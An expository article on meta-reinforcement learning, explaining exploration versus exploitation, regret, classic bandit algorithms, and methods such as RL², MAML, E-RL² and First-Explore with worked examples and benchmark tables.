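# Meta-reinforcement learning and how sequence models learn to explore and exploit

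## The choice between exploring and exploiting, and how regret measures it

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one machine-learning model on many related problems so that it can handle a new one quickly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns a single problem by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In meta-reinforcement learning, each round of training draws a new problem from a family, gives the model several attempts at it, and adds up the reward. To score well, the model has to use its first attempts to identify the problem, then apply what it learned. Researchers showed in 2016 that recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, could learn to do this on simple gambling problems. Researchers have since applied the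 idea to the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, but how well it works there is still an open question.

The choice between exploring and exploiting is a much older problem than neural networks. Exploring means giving up some reward now for information that may raise reward later, while exploiting means doing whatever looks best on present evidence. The choice is difficult because the attempts that teach a learner the most are often not the ones that earn the most reward.

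### Tasks, episodes and policies

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads from each state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as its example. The state holds the picture of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering and braking, and the reward is one for crossing the finish line and zero otherwise. One race is an episode. A discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks the reward for every step of delay, so a fast finish is worth more than a slow one. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state.

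Now suppose the road is slippery, by an amount that varies from track to track and that the driver can't see. Each degree of slipperiness gives a separate Markov decision process, or task, and the family of tasks with their probabilities is the task distribution. Several races in a row on one track make up a trial. The right way to drive the second race depends on how the car behaved in the first, so a rule that looks only at the current frame will not do. The policy has to take in the whole history of the trial:

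$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} = (a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}),$$

where $a$ stands for actions and $r$ for rewards (in a task with changing states, the history includes those too).

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one item at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Large language models are a familiar example. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes them as modelling the probability of sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generating text conditioned on a context. If that context contains past actions and rewards, and the next tokens are read as an action, the model is a history-dependent policy. Its weights can stay fixed throughout the trial while its behaviour changes from one episode to the next, because the context has grown. This in-context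 adaptation forms a fast inner loop, and the slow training that changes the weights across many tasks forms the outer loop. A history-dependent policy does not necessarily adapt well, since a model that ignored every reward in its context would still meet the definition.

Bandit problems are the simplest tasks for studying exploration and exploitation. A learner has several options, called arms, each with a fixed average payoff that the learner doesn't know. It pulls one arm per round and sees only that arm's reward. In the terms above, a bandit problem is a task with a single state, an episode is one pull, and a trial is a run of $n$ pulls. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) traces the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied learning in mice in a T-shaped maze and then in people at a machine with two levers. "One-armed bandit" was already slang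 for a slot machine. In an example from the book, five pulls of the left lever have paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, five pulls of the right have paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and twenty pulls remain. The left lever has averaged 4 dollars and the right 2, but with only five pulls of each, the difference may be due to chance.

In a bandit problem, unlike in general reinforcement learning, pulling an arm does not affect the rewards available later, so the learner never has to steer through a sequence of states. But a pull does change what the learner knows. If that knowledge is counted as part of the state, a bandit becomes a planning problem called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process.

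### Cumulative and simple regret

Raw reward is a poor measure of how well a learner handles this, because tasks differ in what they offer. Fifty successes in a hundred pulls is as good as anyone could expect if the best arm pays half the time, and poor if it pays nine times in ten. Regret corrects for this by comparing the learner with someone who knew the best arm from the start. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines cumulative regret over $n$ pulls as

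$$R(n) = n\,\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu(a)$ is the average payoff of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ is the payoff of the best one. If two arms pay 0.6 and 0.4 on average and the learner pulls the worse one ten times in a hundred, its regret is $10 \times 0.2 = 2$. For tasks with many steps the formula keeps its shape: $\mu^*$ becomes the expected reward per episode of the best policy for that task, and $\mu(a_t)$ becomes the expected reward of the policy the learner followed in episode $t$.

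The rate at which regret grows matters most. If regret grows in proportion to the number of attempts $n$, the learner keeps making the same mistake throughout the trial. If it grows more slowly than $n$, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

Sometimes the attempts themselves don't count. A company may test two page layouts on ten thousand visitors each and care only about which one it keeps afterwards. Simple regret measures the loss on that last decision alone:

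$$r(n) = \mu^* - \mu(\hat a_n),$$

where $\hat a_n$ is the arm the learner recommends after its $n$ pulls.

A learner with low cumulative regret can also achieve fairly low simple regret. If it recommends an arm drawn at random from its own past pulls, its expected loss on that recommendation is its cumulative regret divided by $n$. Low simple regret does not guarantee low cumulative regret, however. Slivkins notes that a learner which simply alternates between the arms and then recommends the best performer can reduce its simple regret almost exponentially fast as $n$ grows. With two arms, this learner spends half its pulls on the worse one, so its cumulative regret grows linearly. A model rewarded on every attempt therefore needs to explore a different amount from one rewarded only on the final attempt, even on identical tasks.

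### Why more reward means less regret

Training algorithms work with reward. They can't usually compute regret, since nobody knows the best policy for most tasks worth training on. Fortunately they don't need to. Suppose tasks $M$ come from a fixed distribution, and write $V^*(M)$ for the expected reward per episode of the best policy for $M$. Averaged over tasks and over luck, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is

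$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[R_\pi(n)\big] = n\,\mathbb{E}_M\big[V^*(M)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{M,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\Big].$$

The first term on the right depends on the tasks and the number of attempts, but not on the policy. The second term is the expected total reward. Each point added to it lowers expected regret by one point, so the policy that maximises expected total reward also minimises expected regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári make the same point for a single environment, where moving from reward to regret only shifts the score by a constant that depends on the environment.

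This requires a fixed task distribution and a score averaged over tasks. If the trainer switches to easier tasks during training, the first term changes, and reward may rise without regret falling. If the goal is to do well on the worst task rather than on average, reward and regret lead to different answers, as the example below shows.

### Greedy choice, UCB, Thompson sampling and the Gittins index

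The greedy rule always pulls the arm that looks best so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) repeats the classic example of how it fails. Each arm pays 0 or 1, and the learner starts with one pull of each. If the best arm gives 0 and another gives 1, the learner never pulls the best arm again, because the other arm's average stays above 0. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, this happens in $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16$ per cent of runs, and every later pull in those runs adds 0.2 to the expected regret. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) summarises work from 2023 proving that such failures still have a substantial probability even after many initial pulls of each arm, and that they also affect learners who start from a prior belief about the payoffs.

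Upper confidence bound methods, or UCB, add a bonus to each arm's average. In the version called UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1, the learner tries every arm once and then pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log n}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the arm's average so far and $n_t(a)$ the number of times the learner has pulled it. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because it has had few pulls, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to try it. With $K$ arms, expected regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{Kn\log n}$, and no method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{Kn}$ on every problem. When the gaps between the arms are fixed and not too small, regret grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Exploring on a schedule that ignores the results, such as pulling a random arm every so often, gives a worse rate of about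 $n^{2/3}$.

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 with medical trials in mind. The learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the arms' mean rewards, and updates it after every reward. Before each pull it draws one possible set of mean rewards from its current belief and plays whichever arm is best in that draw. It therefore picks each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the evidence so far. This means it keeps trying uncertain arms while choosing clearly poor ones less and less often. The method worked well in practice long before anyone could properly explain why. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that its expected regret grows logarithmically.

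The Gittins index applies to a slightly different problem, in which the pulls go on forever and each one counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Grant (2025), in *Advanced Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms*, traces this discounted objective to John Gittins's work of 1979. An arm's index is the fixed reward per pull that would leave the learner indifferent between taking that reward forever and playing the arm with the option to switch to the fixed reward at any time. The learner computes the index separately for each arm and plays the arm with the highest. When the arms are independent and the prior is correct, this policy maximizes expected discounted reward, which UCB and Thompson sampling do not do in general. Computing the index requires the prior and gets heavy outside simple cases.

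### Two arms, worked through

A learner has $n$ pulls to divide between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.6. Arm B is equally likely to always give 1 or always give 0, and one pull of B shows which.

If it stays with A, it earns $0.6n$. If it tries B first, then half the time it finds an arm that pays 1 and earns $n$. The other half it gets 0 once, goes back to A, and earns $0.6(n-1)$. The average is

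$$\tfrac12 n + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.6(n-1) = 0.8n - 0.3.$$

Someone who knew in advance what B paid would earn $0.8n$ on average. The regret of trying B first is therefore 0.3 for any $n$, while the regret of staying with A is $0.2n$.

| Pulls | Best possible | Stay with A | Try B first | Regret, staying with A | Regret, trying B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
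| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 4.0 | 0.3 |

With a single pull, exploring loses. From two pulls on it wins, and the gap keeps widening.

A learner that greedily picks the arm with the highest expected payoff stays with A forever, because B is worth only 0.5 on average and A pays 0.6 whatever B is worth, so pulling A reveals nothing about B. Slivkins and colleagues call the obstacle a decoy, which is an alternative set of payoffs under which the wrong arm would be the best one and would pay exactly what it really pays. Here, if B in fact pays 1, the world in which B pays 0 is a decoy. They prove that when the possible payoff patterns form a known finite set, the greedy rule can get stuck permanently if and only if a decoy exists. If the two payoffs in the example had to add up to a known number, one pull of either arm would reveal both, so there would be no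 decoy and the greedy learner would not get stuck.

Thompson sampling does explore here, but it can be slow to try B. Its draw for B is 1 half the time, so it pulls B with probability one half on each round until it has tried it once. Its expected regret over $n$ pulls is $0.5(1 - 2^{-n})$, which is lower than that of trying B at once when there is one pull, higher when there are two or more, and never above 0.5. The Gittins index of A is 0.6 and that of B is $1/(2-\gamma)$, so the index rule tries B first whenever the discount factor is above one third. Below one third, later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up for the expected loss on the first pull of B.

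The example also shows that worst-case reward and worst-case regret can favour different choices. Worst-case reward favours staying with A at every $n$, because A earns more if B pays nothing. Worst-case regret favours trying B when $n$ is at least 2, because the regret from staying with A is $0.4n$ if B pays 1, while the regret from trying B is at most 0.6, when B pays 0.

Arm B is unusually easy to test, since the learner knows everything about it after one pull. Noisy arms take more pulls to test, so the crossover comes later. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study this tradeoff for arms that give a reward of 0 or 1. They keep the greedy rule but score each arm as $(S+\alpha)/(N+\beta)$, where $S$ counts successes, $N$ counts pulls, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add imaginary successes and pulls, so that an arm needs more bad results before the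 learner drops it. Stronger settings make the learner exponentially less likely to lock onto a bad arm, but also slower to abandon bad arms. With tuned settings, this near-greedy rule matched or beat Thompson sampling and two other strong methods across their experiments. Whether a model explores too little therefore depends on the number of attempts and the family of tasks, and barely exploring may be right in a short trial.

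When a model trains on single pulls, with a new copy of the problem each time, the table shows that A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards A, and more training strengthens that preference. If each trial instead lasts two or more pulls, the model remembers earlier rewards, and it is trained on the total reward, then the highest-scoring policy is to try B first and keep whichever arm gives the higher reward. Training then favours this policy without an added bonus for curiosity.

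Both changes are necessary. Without memory, the model can't act on what it learned from the first pull, so the best it can do over $n$ pulls is $0.6n$ with A. Without credit for later pulls, it gains nothing from the information even if it remembers it. In a trial of two pulls, the cross-episode discount, which is the weight on the second reward relative to the first, has to exceed one half for trying B to be worthwhile. Hoppmann and Scholz make the general point that in meta-reinforcement learning the agent's own actions decide what data it gets, so the training objective has to include cumulative reward explicitly. RL², a recurrent-network method from 2016, was among the first to train this way.

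## Recurrent networks trained over several episodes of one task, 2016 to 2023

In November 2016, two groups published almost the same method for training on whole trials. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) named theirs *RL²* because it uses a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to produce a fast one. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) called their version deep meta-reinforcement learning in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

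Both groups used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it computes a new list of numbers, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the latest input. The weights that determine this computation stay the same throughout the sequence, so any information the network retains about a task has to be in the hidden state.

### How the training runs

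Training in RL² goes as follows:

1. Draw a task from the distribution and set the hidden state to its starting value.
2. Begin an episode. At each step, give the network the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a termination flag, which is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The network updates its hidden state and gives each possible action a probability. Pick an action accordingly.
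3. When the episode ends, begin another on the same task, from a fresh starting state. Leave the hidden state as it is.
4. After $n$ episodes, end the trial. Throw the hidden state away and draw a new task.
5. After many trials, adjust the weights with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that treats each trial as if it were one long episode.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the weights, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $d_t$ for the flag,

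$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, d_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

and for $n$ episodes of $T$ steps each, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, this is the total reward of the trial, so maximising it minimises expected cumulative regret.

The network needs the reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed only that input, the network did no better than chance on every bandit problem, because it had no way to distinguish a good arm from a bad one. The termination flag lets the network distinguish a jump back to the start from a consequence of its own last action. The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning with a recurrent network in that it keeps the hidden state between episodes instead of resetting it. Duan and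 colleagues also tried networks that cleared part of the hidden state after each episode, and found no improvement.

The outer loop requires a lot of data. For bandits, Duan and colleagues trained a network with 256 recurrent units for up to 1,000 weight updates, each on a batch of 250,000 steps. They used Trust Region Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. Training could therefore take up to 250 million pulls to produce a network that does well in its next hundred. Wang and colleagues used much less on a smaller problem, training 48 units on 20,000 trials of 100 pulls, or 2 million pulls in total.

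### What the two loops learn, and how MAML differs

The inner loop's learning rule comes from training and isn't programmed by hand. If the network keeps something like a running average for each arm, or switches from exploring to exploiting after a dozen pulls, it does so because weights that produced this behaviour earned more reward.

The learned rule can be quite unlike the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues tested this on two-armed bandits whose payoffs drifted during the trial, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. A good learner should give more weight to recent rewards in fast-changing trials, because old rewards go out of date sooner. The network could tell which kind of trial it was in only from its rewards, yet it achieved lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling, and a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate. Learning rates fitted to the network's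 choices were higher in the fast-changing trials. The weights were frozen throughout, so the adjustment happened entirely in the hidden state.

Another branch of meta-reinforcement learning keeps a programmed rule in the inner loop. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017, the inner loop is an ordinary gradient step, and the outer loop learns only the weights from which that step starts. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two algorithms side by side. In MAML the agent plays some episodes $D_0^i$ on task $i$ with starting weights $\phi$ and makes the update

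$$\phi_i = \phi + \alpha\,\nabla_\phi \hat J(D_0^i, \pi_\phi),$$

where $\hat J$ estimates the expected reward and $\alpha$ is a step size. It then plays more episodes $D_1^i$ with the adapted weights $\phi_i$, and the outer loop moves the starting point:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \beta\,\nabla_\phi \sum_i \hat J(D_1^i, \pi_{\phi_i}).$$

In MAML, even the fast adaptation changes weights, and it must wait until whole episodes finish. Beck and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that must find out which surfaces are hot. A MAML agent may touch the stove several times before it has enough data for a useful gradient, while a recurrent agent can learn a procedure that never touches a hot surface twice.

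A gradient step, as used in MAML, is a general learning rule that can make progress on a task unlike any in training, given enough data. A recurrent network has only the rule it learned in training, and Beck and colleagues conclude that methods of the RL² kind often struggle outside their training distribution. But Hoppmann and Scholz cite tests in which a simulated animal had to run under conditions outside the training range, where RL² reached a reward of about −150 almost at once and MAML never did better than −400. However, they report that on several locomotion and robot benchmarks, RL² improves a little early in training and then learns hardly anything more.

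### RL² on bandits

Duan and colleagues generated bandit problems by drawing each arm's chance of paying 1 uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained a network for each combination of 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and compared it with hand-designed methods on 1,000 new problems. Here are the average total rewards:

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
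|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
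| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls there is little time to use what one learns, so the greedy rule does almost as well as any other method. By 500 pulls it falls far behind because it explores too little. Thompson sampling can explore too much. With 50 arms and 100 pulls, it is still exploring when the trial ends.

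RL² matches or beats the hand-designed methods in the short trials. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it scores 83.5 to the Gittins index's 82.8. The index is optimal for endless, discounted play, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so a better policy can exist for a trial of fixed length. They tuned the settings of the other methods separately for each row of the results table and gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true prior, so these were not weak baselines.

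In the last row, RL² has a regret of about 51, nearly twice the Gittins index's regret of about 26, though the gap looks small in total reward. The best of $k$ uniformly drawn arms gives an average reward of $k/(k+1)$ per pull, so always pulling the best of 50 arms would give a total of about 490 in 500 pulls, and regret is the shortfall from that total.

The shortfall could arise because the network is too small or has too little memory to track 50 arms, or because the outer loop fails to find good weights. To find out which, Duan and colleagues recorded the Gittins index's choices on many problems and trained the same network to imitate them. The resulting policy performed as well as the index, so the network can solve the problem with the right weights, but the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't find them.

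Duan and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 per step likely contributed. It made a reward 100 pulls ahead count for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward 400 pulls ahead for about 2 per cent. At the start of a 500-pull trial, the training signal therefore gave too little weight to information that would increase reward over the rest of the trial.

### Random decision problems and mazes

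Bandits have no states to move through, so Duan and colleagues also generated random Markov decision processes with 10 states, 5 actions and 10-step episodes. The comparison methods build an explicit model of the environment from experience and plan with it. One of them, OPSRL, extends Thompson sampling by drawing several possible environments from its current belief before each episode and planning optimistically across them. Another, BEB, adds a bonus for states and actions it has seldom tried.

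| Episodes | Greedy | BEB | OPSRL | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134.8 | 150.2 | 144.1 | 156.2 |
| 25 | 368.8 | 427.8 | 425.2 | 445.7 |
| 50 | 769.3 | 917.8 | 930.7 | 936.1 |
| 75 | 1172.9 | 1422.6 | 1449.2 | 1428.8 |
| 100 | 1578.5 | 1935.1 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² leads up to 50 episodes and trails after that. Ten episodes make 100 steps, an average of two per combination of state and action, which is too few to estimate the whole environment. Duan and colleagues think the network does well there because it is trained to work with this little data, so it settles for a decent plan earlier than methods designed to be right in the long run. They attribute the loss of its advantage in longer trials, which also occurred with the bandits, to a harder optimisation problem in the outer loop.

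In the last test, the agent had to find a target in a maze that it saw only as images from its own position. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. A training trial had two episodes in the same small maze, so the best plan was to search efficiently in the first and walk straight to the target in the second. On new small mazes, the average successful path shortened from 52.4 steps in the first episode to 39.1 in the second, and the second path was at least as short as the first in 91.7 per cent of mazes. In larger mazes than any from training, that figure fell to 71.4 per cent. When the agent had five episodes, its paths did not get any shorter after the second, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and started searching again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

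### Structure shared by a family of tasks

Duan and colleagues mostly used tasks with little structure in common, while Wang and colleagues were more interested in families of tasks that share a regularity a learner can exploit. On two independent arms over 100 pulls, Wang and colleagues' network beat UCB and Thompson sampling and did somewhat worse than the Gittins index. They then linked the arms so that the two success rates added up to 1, so a pull of either arm gave information about both. On linked arms, networks trained on linked arms did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms because they relied on a link that wasn't there. Training on easy linked problems, with success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, carried over well to hard ones with rates of 0.4 and 0.6, but training only on the hard problems carried over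 poorly.

In these problems the network could succeed by always choosing the arm that looked best. To see whether it would give up reward for information, Wang and colleagues built a problem with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good arm, so a reward of 0.2 meant arm 2. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any other arm, but the agent can then collect 5 on each of the four remaining pulls, for an expected total of 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms one by one until the good one turns up gives an expected total of 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the arm it identified. Thompson sampling, even with the true prior, searched through the ordinary arms instead.

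The same approach also worked with images. In a task modelled on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys, each trial showed the network the same two pictures up to ten times, with left and right shuffled. One picture always gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. After training, the network guessed on the first showing and picked the rewarded picture from the second showing on, including for pictures it had never seen in training. But even with the best settings, only 43 per cent of runs reached this level with a two-layer recurrent network, and 26 per cent with a one-layer network. The bandit results are also selective, since they average the best 5 of 100 runs with different settings, though Wang and colleagues chose those five on one half of the test problems and scored them on the other half.

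### Leaving early episodes unrewarded

RL² counts reward from the first step of the trial. Beck and colleagues write the objective in a more general form, in which the first $K$ of $n$ episodes earn nothing:

$$J_K(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_M\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{i=K+1}^{n} G(\tau_i)\Big],$$

where $G(\tau_i)$ is the total discounted reward of episode $i$. Setting $K=0$ gives the RL² objective, apart from how it discounts. Setting $K=n-1$ leaves only the final episode, and a policy that maximises this minimises simple regret. Earlier episodes then matter only for what they reveal.

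The choice of $K$ can greatly change the best policy. In the earlier two-armed example, arm A always gives 0.6 and arm B either always gives 1 or always gives 0. If B's bad outcome is −10 instead of 0, trying B first gives an expected total of $0.8n - 5.3$ over $n$ pulls, against $0.6n$ for staying with A. Under summed reward, trying B is therefore worthwhile only in trials of 27 pulls or more. If only the last pull counts, trying B is worthwhile in trials of two pulls or more, because the −10 from the first pull isn't counted.

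Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, modified RL² and called the result E-RL². E-RL² treats the first $p$ episodes of each trial as exploring episodes. The network still receives the rewards from these episodes as input, so it can learn about the task from them, but the outer loop sets those rewards to zero when it computes the weight update. Actions in the exploring episodes therefore get credit only for reward received after those episodes end.

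The researchers tested E-RL² on Krazy World, a grid world in which the meaning of each colour changes from task to task. A colour may mark a goal worth 1, a deadly square, ice, a lock, or one of several other things, and the agent has to find out which. RL² did poorly, and its results varied widely between runs. The researchers saw it find one goal and then stop exploring. E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods compared. In a set of mazes, E-RL² solved many, while RL² solved them only occasionally.

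The scoring partly explains the gap between E-RL² and RL². Stadie and colleagues gave each recurrent agent three episodes to explore and reported results on the fourth and fifth. E-RL² trains for almost exactly this measure, while RL² trains to earn reward in all five episodes. Still, an agent that stops at one goal when there are several would probably also score lower on reward summed over all five.

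MAML has a related difficulty. Its outer loop rewards the adapted policy, but the original version treats the first batch of episodes as given, so the actions that gathered the data get no credit for how useful it was. Stadie and colleagues added a term that gives them this credit and called the method E-MAML. It learned faster than MAML on Krazy World, though MAML eventually reached a comparable score. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later analysis found that the original MAML doesn't learn a good exploration strategy. E-MAML does better, but it assigns credit poorly to individual actions.

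### When exploring has to cost reward first

Leaving early episodes unrewarded makes sense if the reward earned in them doesn't matter. If it does matter, the designer wants the policy that maximizes reward summed over all episodes. Norman and Clune (2023) argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that training on this sum can still fail, however long it continues, when exploring lowers immediate reward and raises later reward only if the agent reliably exploits what it found.

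Their explanation concerns the start of training, when the network can't yet use what it finds by exploring. It gives up reward to explore and gains little in return, so the outer loop makes exploring less likely. Once the network stops exploring, it has no more chances to learn how to use the results.

The two-armed example, with B paying 1 or 0 again, shows where the threshold lies. Suppose the agent tries B first and afterwards picks the better arm with probability $q$ on each pull. Each later pull then earns $0.3 + 0.5q$ on average. Staying with A earns 0.6 every time and requires no memory at all. Over $n$ pulls, trying B first comes out ahead only if

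$$q > 0.6 + \frac{0.2}{n-1}.$$

An untrained network picks at random, so $q$ is about one half. This is below the threshold at any trial length, and training at first pushes the network away from B. The network gets stuck if it stops trying B before $q$ rises past 0.6.

In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed problem, exploring also reduced immediate reward, but a network trained on summed reward learned to explore. The size of the reward for the right arm may explain the difference. An agent that always pulls one ordinary arm expects a total reward of 7 over five pulls. An agent that pulls the informative arm first does better once it picks the right arm afterwards about 15 per cent of the time, and random picks are right about 9 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also gave the network a bonus for varied choices early in training and gradually removed it.

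Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, avoids this problem by training two policies. The explore policy plays a series of episodes on a task, adding each one to a shared record. After each explore episode, the exploit policy uses the record to play one episode for reward. An exploit episode counts as good if its return at least matches the best so far in the trial. An explore episode counts as good if the exploit episode right after it beats the best return so far. Training teaches each policy to imitate its own good episodes. The explore policy's rewards don't count toward its score, so it isn't penalized for exploration that earns low reward.

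After training, the researchers run the explore policy for $k$ episodes and the exploit policy for the remaining $n-k$. They try different values of $k$ on new tasks and keep the value with the highest total reward, which requires no retraining. Total reward is still the final goal, but the method uses it only in this last step.

The First-Explore paper compared its method with RL² and two later related methods, VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD trains a separate component to infer which task the agent is facing, and HyperX adds a bonus for reaching novel states that fades to zero over training. The comparison used three kinds of task, two of which had both a version where exploring reduces reward and a version where it doesn't.

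In the bandit, the first of ten arms gives a fixed reward, and the others have average rewards drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Leaving the first arm lowers the expected reward at first when the fixed reward is 0.5, but not when it's 0. In the treasure room, a 9-by-9 grid contains eight objects that the agent can't see until it steps on them. In one version, each object is worth between −4 and 2, so an unknown object is worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so the agent has to return to a positive object more than three times to make up for the average loss on a first visit. In the other version, values run from 0 to 2, so exploring loses no reward. The third task, Ray Maze, has three visible goals in a walled maze. Each gives a reward of 1 with 30 per cent probability and −1 otherwise, and the agent can collect only one per episode.

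| Task | Does exploring cost reward? | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 100 pulls | Yes | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, 100 pulls | No | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Treasure room, 10 episodes | Yes | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Treasure room, 10 episodes | No | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Ray Maze | Yes | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

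The two bandit results for RL² are the most convincing comparison in the table. Raising the first arm's payoff from 0 to 0.5 can only increase the reward available, yet the reward of RL² fell from 117.9 to 56.1. Four of its five training runs learned to pull the first arm every time and earned exactly 50. In the treasure room, RL² and VariBAD learned to stand almost still, and in Ray Maze they turned on the spot and never reached a goal. Giving HyperX ten times as much training in the treasure room did not change its final result.

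First-Explore came close to the best possible score in some of these. No policy can average more than 0.64 in Ray Maze. On the costly bandit, First-Explore also beat Thompson sampling (123.3) and UCB1 (116.8). First-Explore's average reward per pull stayed near zero for about ten pulls, then jumped to near the best possible.

First-Explore differs from the other three methods in more than its objective. It runs on a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and learns by imitating its own good episodes, while the others use recurrent networks and standard policy optimisation. It also did better on the versions where exploring loses no reward, so part of its lead must come from something other than the change of objective. Norman and Clune claim an advantage only where exploring means giving up reward. They didn't compare First-Explore with E-RL², which also removes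 the penalty for early exploring. They criticise E-RL² because its outer loop has to determine which of several unrewarded episodes helped, and because the number of exploring episodes is fixed before training, for easy and hard tasks alike.

First-Explore has its own weakness here, because it rewards each explore episode only for the exploit episode right after it. Norman and Clune give the example of someone who has four days to survey a plain and starts from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as any other route, but the walker must then cross old ground on every later day. Surveying one quarter of the plain each day covers just as much new ground on the first day and far more over all four. Rewarding a policy one day at a time doesn't favour the quarters over the spiral. Norman and Clune suggest crediting each explore episode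 with a weighted sum of all the exploit returns that follow.

### Choosing the objective

The choice of $K$ depends first on whether early attempts have consequences when the trained system is in use. Beck and colleagues' kitchen robot can break things in a customer's home from its first minute there, so every episode should count, and $K=0$ is right. A program that can practise in a simulator before one real run should be trained with $K$ equal to the number of practice runs it will get. If it has more free episodes in training than in use, it will learn to explore for too long, and if it has fewer, it will stop exploring too early. The same choice arises for language agents that retry a task, and their trainers have tried both final-episode and discounted rewards.

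If reward from every episode counts, whether training on the sum will work depends on how much reward the agent must give up to take its first informative action. On ordinary bandits with uniformly drawn payoffs, an untried arm looks about as good as any other, and RL² learned to explore without help. When a safe option beats the average unknown one, as in the versions of Norman and Clune's tasks where exploring sacrifices reward, a designer should check early in training whether the agent has stopped trying alternatives. The reward curve may not show this, because it can be smooth and stable once the agent has settled on the safe option. If the agent has stopped, possible remedies include not counting reward from early episodes during training, using separate policies for exploring and exploiting, and starting with tasks in which exploring leads to reward more easily.

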